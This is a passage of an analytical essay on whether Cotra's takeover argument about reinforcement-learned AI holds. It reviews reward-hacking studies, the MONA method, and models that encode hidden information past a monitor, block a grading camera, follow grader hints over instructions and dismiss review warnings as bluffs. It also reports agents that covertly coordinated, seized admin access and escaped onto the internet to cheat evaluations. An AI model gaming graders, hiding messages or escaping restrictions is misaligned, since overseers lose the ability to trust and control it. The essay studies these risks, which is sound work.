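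EleutherAI next trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of cheat and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for flaws, a Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS 20B, each exploited about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent, but Qwen exploited less than 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS did so more readily when not asked to.

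This fits Alex Turner's point that RL can't strengthen behaviour that a model never tries, and it fits the arithmetic of group-relative scoring. Suppose a model tries a certain cheat once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then has only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing it, so nearly every group provides no training signal about cheating. But a run as long as R1-Zero's includes more than five million attempts. If every question allowed the cheat, the model would try it about 5,300 times at that rate, and more in practice, because each success would make the next one more likely. Small experiments may therefore miss behaviour that a company's training would produce. EleutherAI's result is good evidence that a flawed test isn't enough to produce a cheat quickly, but weaker evidence about much larger models and much longer training.

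### From fooling tests to fooling people

Without human raters, Cotra's argument needs another reason to expect a model to deceive people. Anthropic found a possible one in November 2025. According to Rogero, when the company's researchers let a model learn to cheat on automatically scored programming tasks, the model also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt the systems monitoring it and to sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, which hid part of the problem.

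Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest the same thing. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the models crashed the system in early July. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own tests. Cotra, by then at METR, helped to investigate the incident. The apparent aim, a higher test score, is far smaller than the permanent control that Alex seeks. But the models pursued it by escaping human restrictions, and no human rater had to reward them for doing so.

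## Does it matter how long and varied the tasks are, and whether only results are scored?

Flawed scoring helps explain why the OpenAI models cheated, but not why they kept cheating for so long or how they came up with plans they had never practised. Three other features of Cotra's recipe might explain both: Alex trains on many kinds of task, some of its episodes are very long, and much of its reward depends on results.

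Task variety, task length and scoring by results play different roles in the argument. Varied tasks make a general ability to plan more useful than a set of fixed habits. Long tasks let a plan earn reward for something that happens much later. When only results are scored, a step can earn reward even if no human would have approved it.

Training can have some of these features without the others. A model that learns only chess plays long games and gets its reward from the result, but its tasks don't vary. A chatbot that practises single questions on every subject has varied but short tasks.

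### Habits or plans?

Suppose a model could learn either a trick that earns 10 extra points on one kind of task, or a habit of working out what the scorer looks for, which earns 4 extra points on every kind. If the training has only one kind of task, the trick earns more. If it has five, all equally common, the trick earns an average of 2 points per task and the habit still earns 4. A large model could learn a trick for each of the five and earn more than the habit would. But with a thousand kinds of task it would need a thousand tricks, and those tricks might not help on a new kind. So Cotra expects very varied training to favour the habit.

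Varied tasks may not be enough to make models safer, though some researchers hope they will be. Cotra describes an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow, so the agent learned to go after yellow things. If the gems had come in many colours, it would more likely have learned to go after gems. Similarly, varied tasks might leave honest, helpful work as the only thing all the rewarded behaviour has in common. But Alex's tasks also share a scorer, so "do whatever the scorer rewards" fits them at least as well as "be honest and helpful".

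### How varied has training become?

An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. It might be a folder of code or a working copy of a website. A task is an instruction and a way of grading the attempt, so one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which argues for more environments, counts an environment as new only if its rules change. Otherwise, the developer has added tasks to an old environment.

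The current wave of building training environments began with mathematics and programming, after OpenAI trained its o1 model in 2024 on problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell environments. Environments for office work were growing fast, with models practising tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records on copies of Slack, Excel and Airbnb. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of Slack could cost $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Some environments covered AI research itself, including the task of training a small language model as fast as possible.

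Developers have also automated much of the work of building training tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for Qwen, a Chinese model family, that turns bug fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub into programming tasks with tests. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system in which three separate AI agents build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem.

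Training on more environments seems to produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments with 10,000 tasks. Training on only ten environments made a model much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), a study of models that operate apps through the screen, results improved steadily as training environments increased from 240 to 969. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports substantial gains from RL on artificial agent tasks alone.

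These studies don't show whether the variety of environments matters more than the sheer amount of practice. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out by changing one ingredient at a time. They measured loss as −log(p), where p is the success rate on held-out problems, and fitted this curve:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the amount of the ingredient, such as the number of environments. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much of it the developer added, K sets the scale, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code, the fitted values of α imply the following:

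| What the developer doubles | α | Fall in the removable part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Different tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

He and colleagues found that a completely new setting, such as another app or another company's code, helped more than a new set of tools in a familiar one. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tested.

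The experiments used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and measured only success, so they don't show whether the general skill the models picked up included thinking about the scorer. EleutherAI's small models exploited some kinds of flaw they hadn't practised on, but one model rarely did so unless told to look for flaws. So variety probably helps cheating carry over to new tasks, as it does with honest skills, but the evidence about cheating is much thinner.

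Cotra's forecast of varied training looks right. The criterion was that one model should receive RL on at least four of her five kinds of task. Mathematics, software and question answering all qualify. Office work is the fourth if it counts as business advice, although updating customer records is very different from suggesting a new product. Most of this evidence also describes the industry as a whole, so it doesn't quite establish that the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI meet the criterion.

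Cotra's argument also depends on the variety of the tasks. It requires a planner that can cope with situations it wasn't trained for, because no training task consists of taking over the world. Pretraining on varied text might supply some of this generality, but the poor result with ten environments suggests that narrow RL can damage it.

### How long is a long episode?

Cotra imagined single episodes of many millions of timesteps, each covering a whole research project. If a timestep is one keystroke and Alex types five a second, 5 million timesteps would take 278 hours, or about seven 40-hour weeks. Today's agents can write a whole command or program in one step, so their step counts aren't directly comparable with Alex's. The time a human expert would need is a better measure of task length.

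She wasn't committed to this length. A footnote to the *Appendices* suggests that Magma might break long episodes into shorter chunks, and that this might make the model less likely to seek power.

A longer episode gives a model more ways to cheat. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. A flattering reply is a single-step hack, because one bad action earns the reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two. For example, a model might first weaken a test and later submit code that only the weakened test would accept. Long episodes leave time for this kind of preparation. They also let a model interfere with the tools people use to check its work, and reach situations that people don't know how to judge.

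Headlines about AI agents completing day-long or week-long tasks usually refer to tests of finished models, which may be able to complete longer tasks than any they were trained on. The headlines therefore don't show that training episodes have become this long.

There is less evidence about training episodes themselves. The artificial tasks in *GUI-GENESIS* take about as many steps as real tasks on a screen, which suggests that they are realistic but not especially long. Barber and Denain found growing interest in longer tasks. One founder of an environment company called them the future direction, but the founder's example, in which an agent works through several browser tabs before submitting something, is far shorter than a seven-week research project. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) mentions new training environments meant to teach models to stay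 within their instructions during long tasks, but gives no lengths.

To meet the criterion for Cotra's long episodes, the longest RL tasks had to take a human expert at least a working week. None of these accounts gives task length in expert hours, so the result is undecided.

### Rewarding the steps

Process-based reward is the obvious remedy for plans that no human would approve. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues studied feedback on the steps as well as the answers to mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues continued this work in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues describe its purpose as giving more detailed feedback and encouraging good working. Those papers are now of historical interest, since a model solving a word problem has few chances to do anything underhand.

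Feedback on steps also makes training more efficient. A study by He and colleagues compared rewards for results alone with rewards that added at least three checks along the way. Adding the checks had the same benefit as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts at each task. A developer might therefore adopt process-based reward even without caring about safety.

But adding rewards for steps doesn't remove the incentive for a multi-step hack. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. An evaluator scores the tests for correctness, without checking how much they cover, and the program scores well if it passes them. With invented numbers:

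| The model's tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Even when the evaluator scores every step, ordinary RL favours trivial tests because it maximises the total reward across all steps. When the model writes the tests, it gains from anything that makes the program easier to pass off as correct later.

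Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proposed a method that breaks this link. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Under ordinary RL, each action gets credit for the sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it gets credit only for this:

rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward at timestep t, and aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training doesn't look past the current step, so any foresight comes from the overseer. In the example, both sets of tests score 0.9 at the first step, so MONA gives the model no reason to prefer the trivial ones, and it gives a reason to prefer the thorough ones only if the overseer approves of them more. The overseer doesn't need to know about the trick for this to hold.

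### What happened when researchers tried MONA?

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, giving both methods the same scores for each step. In one setting, a small Gemini model had to write tests and then a program. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on good tests it had never been given. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The setup was rather artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer so that RL had something to improve. They thought this probably affected the learning in subtle ways.

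In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

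The experiment is good evidence that later rewards can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but not that penalties from a monitor cause this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model hid the nationality anyway. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the RL began.

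The third setting was a grid game in which the model should push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it sees a block go in. A cheating model can block the camera's view with one block and then score with both. Each block earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. A game lasts only 50 moves, so a second block always earns more than the extra moves lose. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the team released, that the model trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5 per cent of games. The model trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9 per cent of games.

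The overseer in that game had perfect foresight, which real overseers lack. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good behaviour from examples. In his best run with such a model, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 per cent of the time. The lack of cheating isn't good evidence of safety when the agent rarely managed to do anything. The agent may have needed more training, since Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

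The source of the approval matters more than its accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could work with quite poor foresight, provided that the approval didn't depend on what happened next. When they replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the model learned to send hidden hints to the copy. Developers who want to avoid human judgement might prefer an automatic check of the final result, which takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but using it as the approval would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

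### The price of approval

A model trained with MONA won't learn a strategy that its overseer can't understand, even if the strategy is excellent. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have discouraged it. Magma is racing to get discoveries of this kind from Alex, and it would get fewer of them if it used MONA.

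The developer can compromise by crediting each action for results up to a few steps later. In the grid game, this made both good performance and cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, because those models posed limited risks and better monitoring seemed enough.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. A model could also flatter a user or mislead the overseer about how useful an action would be. A developer therefore has to keep each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and it cannot do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable model.

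In Cotra's argument, Magma's evaluators inspect Alex's actions as well as its results, so the argument doesn't depend on a company scoring only results. It does depend, at least for a model that seeks reward, on earlier steps getting credit for later rewards. Most environments that Barber and Denain describe fit this part of the recipe, because a grader scores the finished attempt. OpenAI is now making more use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for stopping when a task is broken. This change is sensible, but by itself it doesn't stop earlier steps from getting credit for later rewards, just as scoring the tests didn't in the example.

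A company that trained its leading model with something like MONA would depart from the recipe in an important way. The training would remove the incentive for long, hidden plans but leave much of the incentive to deceive people one step at a time. The model might still pursue long, hidden plans for reasons that did not come from its RL rewards.

### Can short episodes produce long aims?

The ability to plan far ahead is the easier part. A model can learn to plan further ahead than its training directly rewards, just as models trained to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs. Its training text also includes accounts of military campaigns, company strategies and scientific careers, so it can learn what a year-long plan looks like without year-long training episodes.

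Lasting aims are different because RL gives no reward for what happens after the episode, so effort spent on next week may reduce the model's reward now. If training is good at removing wasted effort, it should tend to remove such aims. But an aim that doesn't reduce reward during training could survive, especially if the model rarely has a chance to act on it.

Cotra gave a reason to expect some aims to outlast training while discussing OpenAI's agents on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026. Patel asked why the agents cared about an evaluation that would never change their parameters. She replied that a model that tried only when it believed it was in training would be useless to customers, so the company would keep training until it got one that kept trying. That explains why a model would work hard on whatever task it has, but not why it would want anything after the task is over.

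In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together over several days to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra thought training had directly reinforced some of the behaviours involved. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate, and its report indicated that some training runs had also rewarded unauthorised communication and attempts to get round restrictions. But the agents couldn't have learned the whole plan this way, because they had never carried it out in training. She compared them to people, who have instincts from evolution but also a general ability to plan, which they can use to pursue evolutionarily new goals such as becoming a senator.

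This is close to what Cotra expected varied training to produce. She also said on the podcast that the aims behind cheating had become longer-term. A year earlier, a typical cheat took minutes, such as finding the tests and editing them. The most ambitious ones in METR's earlier risk report took hours. The agents in July seemed willing to start projects that might take weeks. Some collected information and access without knowing how these would help, and some risked their own scores to help the other agents.

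OpenAI had allowed agents to delegate work and talk to one another in a fraction of its training samples. In most of the rest, it intended them to work alone. It believes that the unauthorised collaboration grew out of the authorised kind. In Cotra's 2022 story, Alex's copies work together only after deployment. A takeover by many copies requires them to cooperate, so practice in cooperating during training makes that part of the story easier to believe. Such practice may also explain the agents' generosity. Patel suggested that training might have rewarded groups for their joint success, in which case an agent that helped the others was doing what it had been trained to do.

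The incident is strong evidence that models can improvise plans lasting several days. It is much weaker evidence that they have aims which outlast their tasks, because most of what the agents did was still aimed at a score on the evaluation. The incident also cannot show what episode length contributed. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of one model on short and long episodes, with everything else the same, and then offer both a way to cheat that takes a week to work.

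The argument probably doesn't depend on week-long training episodes, since a model could learn to plan from pretraining and varied tasks. Shorter episodes might limit how far ahead a pure reward-seeker plans, but a developer would have to shorten them drastically for this to help. In the loan experiment, an episode had only two steps, and the model still learned to use the first to cheat in the second.

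## Does it matter whether capability comes from reinforcement learning or from pretraining?

If a model can learn to plan from pretraining, RL may contribute less to its abilities than Cotra's story suggests. This could weaken her argument, because Alex learns to deceive people by being rewarded for deception. A model that got nearly all its abilities from predicting human writing would have had far less practice at earning high scores.

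### What "HFDT scales far" requires

Cotra's scaling assumption is that larger models, trained on more and harder tasks, will eventually be able to advance frontier science on their own, and that developers can build them with the same high-level strategy of prediction, imitation and RL.

Pretraining belongs to that strategy, so evidence that it matters a great deal doesn't refute her.

The assumption would be wrong if models stopped improving well short of independent research, no matter how large they grew or how hard their tasks were. It would also be wrong if research ability required a different strategy, such as linking many specialised models by hand. A model that could do research after pretraining alone, with RL adding almost nothing, would be an odder case, because scaling up training would have worked without the feedback or the diverse tasks.

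Better algorithms are harder to classify. Cotra wrote that only model size and the kind of tasks would have to change, but elsewhere she allowed for better data and a different network design. A more efficient way of doing the same three stages seems to fit what she meant.

### A chance of about zero

In 2022, a PhD student in machine learning at Cambridge commented on Cotra's essay that baseline HFDT had approximately no chance of producing a system that could do the whole of research. The student took a list of ten steps in research from Karnofsky's writing and picked out five that seemed to need significant breakthroughs:

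- thinking of hypotheses
- thinking of experiments to test them
- judging which experiments are worth running
- choosing a hypothesis in the light of the results
- judging how good the finished paper is

People find it hard to give good feedback on these steps, the rewards would be rare, and episodes could be extremely long. If the only reward comes after a million actions, training has a single number for telling the useful actions from the useless ones. RL from human feedback had worked in narrow settings, with short episodes and frequent, accurate rewards. The student expected it to produce at most a research assistant, which might make some research more efficient but couldn't complete the loop.

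One reply pointed out that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so poor human judgement need not be an obstacle there. Another said that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was only five years old. A sceptic in 2017 could have used the same kind of argument to rule out many things that language models have since learned to do. The student answered that this objection would work against any claim that a breakthrough was needed. That is fair, because past surprises don't show that researchers will overcome the next obstacle.

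The reply about mathematics has held up very well. OpenAI tested its models on open problems for more than a year before one began to produce groundbreaking results. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist says it felt surreal for former mathematicians there to see answers to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a Slack thread.

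Research as a whole is harder to score. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control, and much of the gain came from using models as research assistants. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary posted by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

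The student was right about the assistant role, at least up to October 2026, but badly underestimated what an assistant could do. An assistant that helps a leading company improve its models about twice as fast is much closer to Cotra's premise than to a chance of zero. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, about twelvefold for those using the best internal model. The two figures don't have to conflict. If AI makes 55 per cent of a project twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project finishes about twice as fast. But METR (2026) had advised great caution about earlier reports of this kind, and staff polls are still weak evidence.

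The student's worry about judgement still has some support. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. In July, METR also warned that agents might do well on textbook exercises in training algorithms but be unable to improve the highly tuned algorithms that leading companies use.

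The claim about method is harder to check than the claim about ability. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which leaves better methods as a likely cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made the same strategy more efficient or found a new strategy. The methods developers have published still look like training on prediction followed by RL.

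### How much of the training is RL?

By DeepSeek's figures, training the base model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and the extra training for R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000, or about 5 per cent of the total. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company reported using more than 10 per cent as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining, or at least 9 per cent of the two together. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computing power for RL as for pretraining.

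RL counted as contributing much to a model's capability if it used at least a tenth of all training compute and clearly improved performance on research tasks. Whether it met this criterion at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is undecided, because these published shares come from other developers. Outside analysts have guessed that leading companies' RL compute was between a tenth of their pretraining compute and nearly equal to it. That would make RL between 9 and almost 50 per cent of the total, a range that spans the threshold.

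Companies had good reasons to put more into RL. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old trend in pretraining would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

RL was cheap to expand at first because it was a small part of the training budget. If RL takes 1 per cent of the budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it for 9 per cent more money. Once RL takes half the budget, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, when the cheap gains ran out.

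Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But these models also use more computing power to answer each question, so the timing doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL.

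### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

In 2025, researchers argued over whether RL teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL by giving each many attempts at the same problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with this probability:

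1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model can solve a problem only once in 50 attempts, a test with one attempt will usually miss this ability, while a test with 256 attempts will nearly always find it. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance with 1 attempt | Chance with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, before RL | 30% | Almost 100% |
| Problem B, before RL | 2% | 99% |
| Problem A, after RL | 90% | Almost 100% |
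| Problem B, after RL | 0% | 0% |

RL has made the model more reliable on problem A, which raised its average first-attempt score across the two problems from 16 to 45 per cent. But RL has also removed the unusual line of thought that sometimes solved problem B, so the trained model can solve only problem A, while the base model can solve both with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that the RL methods of the time mostly made better use of what the base model could already do.

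Researchers at the chip company Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Short RL on a narrow set of problems may therefore mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, while longer and more varied RL can add new ones. Both studies used far less RL than leading companies use in 2026.

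The distinction matters less for long tasks than for single questions. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the base model has a 30 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will finish about one project in 29 billion. If RL raises the chance per step to 90 per cent, the model will finish 12 per cent of them. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but only the trained model has a realistic chance of finishing the project. Whether this counts as a new ability hardly matters for Cotra's purposes.

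Whether capability comes from RL or pretraining also matters little for deception. A base model trained on novels, memoirs and court reports can already produce a lie, so RL only has to make lying more common where it is rewarded.

### Does RL keep paying off?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with more RL. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. The fraction of the possible gain that a model has made after C units of computing power is:

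1 / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

M is the amount of computing power that brings half the gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model has made 91 per cent of its gain at ten times M and 99 per cent at a hundred times M, so more of the same training beyond that point adds very little.

The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so its flattening doesn't rule out the claim that HFDT scales far. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model levelled off at a higher score. Cotra assumed that developers would make the models larger and the tasks harder, and either change can start a new curve before the old one flattens.

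### What OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows

Forecasters who expected a slowdown assumed that reinforcement learning would run out of easy gains while pretraining improved at its old pace. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining had suddenly improved much faster.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss when a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI calculated it on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of L means the model gives the right token a typical probability of e^(−L).

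| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The improvement from 37 to 47 per cent compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a loss of 0.76 makes the correct text about 10 billion times as probable as a loss of 0.99 does.

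In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the steep acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

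The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could have the same loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

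The loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. But it still treats pretraining as the main source of intelligence, and describes RL as one of several ways to bring out abilities the model already has. For example, GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models.

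That description fits 2026 better than the two years before it. GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4 despite having a similar loss, which is hard to explain if pretraining is nearly everything. But OpenAI links the fall in loss in 2026 to sudden advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, and that fall shouldn't have mattered much if RL were nearly everything. The link is only a correlation, as Mowshowitz points out, because many things about the models were improving at once.

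Cotra's recipe includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't fix their shares, so a developer can shift effort from one to the other and still follow the recipe.

### Does a model keep the character it learned from people?

How much capability comes from each source matters more to the argument about Alex's aims. Human writing contains plenty of lies and ambition, but it describes few people who work hard at mathematics problems as part of a secret plan to gain power. If RL changes a model only slightly, the model may still think roughly as a person would, and most people who try hard at a task just want to finish it. The more RL changes the model, the more reward can replace those motives with others.

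*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) makes the optimistic case by comparing how much information RL and pretraining add. The essay estimates that a few megabytes of example transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model. That would not be enough to turn random numbers into a base model, since what pretraining teaches fills terabytes. RL therefore seems to make a small correction to a model learned mostly from human writing.

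R1-Zero's training gives a similar figure. It made about 5.3 million attempts, each scored right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Leaving out the reward for format, that comes to at most 0.67 megabytes, about as much as the text of a novel. According to the essay, nearly all of this went into learning which mathematical strategies work. R1 was probably making its full effort within the first ten of its 10,000 or so training steps, so RL had little left to teach it about its goals.

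But a small amount of information can make a big difference if the model has already learned the relevant concepts. A director can turn an actor's hero into a villain with one sentence, because the actor knows what villains are like. Similarly, "do whatever the grader rewards" is a short instruction for a model that has learned about graders and rewards from its training data. The essay considers this possibility but argues that current models lack information about how their work will be graded and would have trouble predicting it. Training would therefore more easily produce a character who likes solving problems than one who works out the grading each time.

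Cotra argues that Alex could gain situational awareness from its reading, before RL begins. If she is right, reducing the amount of RL gives only limited protection, because the model needs just enough RL to learn that its knowledge of the grader is useful.

OpenAI expects models to get even better at recognising when they are being trained or tested as the pretraining loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. This supports Cotra's forecast that models will be aware of their situation. Better pretraining makes a model more capable without any reward, but it also makes the model better informed about its situation.

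Pretraining is also no longer a purely human influence, because models now learn from text that other models wrote. OpenAI accepts that newer methods can make the stages harder to tell apart. The habit of mentioning goblins began with a reward given to one model and spread to others through their training data. A model could pick up worse habits in the same way before its own RL started.

### Models that reason about their grader

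*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* also uses models' written reasoning as evidence. R1 knows a great deal about AI training, can think for long enough to consider a takeover plan, and sometimes cheats. According to the essay, a model like this might have seemed in 2022 to have a non-negligible chance of scheming to protect long-term goals. Yet R1's reasoning in ordinary training contains no trace of scheming. The same is true of R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek never trained its reasoning to look harmless.

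The author lowered their estimate of the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold would be schemers, from about 25 per cent to about 15. The estimate allows for whatever safety measures companies might use, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25 per cent for methods like Cotra's baseline. The author still considers 15 per cent very high.

A commenter replied that the essay was wrong about OpenAI's models. In many settings, a version of o3 from late in its capability training, before any safety training, produced long speculation about what the reward looked like. Researchers built a simple test in which the model had to output a number and the instructions conflicted with a hint that the grader would reward an odd number. The late version followed the hint more often than either an earlier version or the o3 that OpenAI released.

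The researchers then made the hint harder to use. They wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, and the model decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. They also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, but it still sometimes followed it. When they warned that people would review the reasoning in every such case, the model often decided that the warning was a bluff.

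This is fairly close to Cotra's description of playing the training game. RL for capability made the model think more about its grader, and the model put its guesses about the grader ahead of people's instructions. This result counts against the view that RL teaches only better problem-solving. The 2025 essayist replied that the commenter's examples came from settings designed to encourage rule-breaking, and agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training.

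The o3 result doesn't show that the model wanted anything beyond its score. A model that values reward for itself and a schemer that wants reward as a means to power might think about the grader equally often. One researcher thought nobody could tell which kind this model was. Asking it didn't help, because it treated nearly every question as another test and reasoned about what the questioner wanted it to think. The same researcher doubted it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but only because it couldn't yet manage long tasks.

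Safety training seems to have reduced the behaviour without removing it. The released o3 still cheated at times, and it behaved better partly because it had learned to recognise alignment tests. In samples of more recent use, OpenAI reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading in only about 0.01 per cent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies, although one o3 researcher suspected these figures were too low.

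Good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 that compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

How much the absence of scheming should reassure someone also depends on what they expected. One AI safety researcher recalls thinking in 2024 that models as capable as those of early 2026 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being schemers. Someone with that view learns very little when no schemer turns up, because they already thought that result 98 per cent likely. The result is also weak evidence against Cotra's argument, which doesn't predict long-term scheming in models that can't yet carry out long-term plans. Her argument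 does predict that RL will make a capable model attend to its grader at the expense of its instructions, and this happened with o3, a model far weaker than Alex.

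## Which simplifications can be false without harming the argument?

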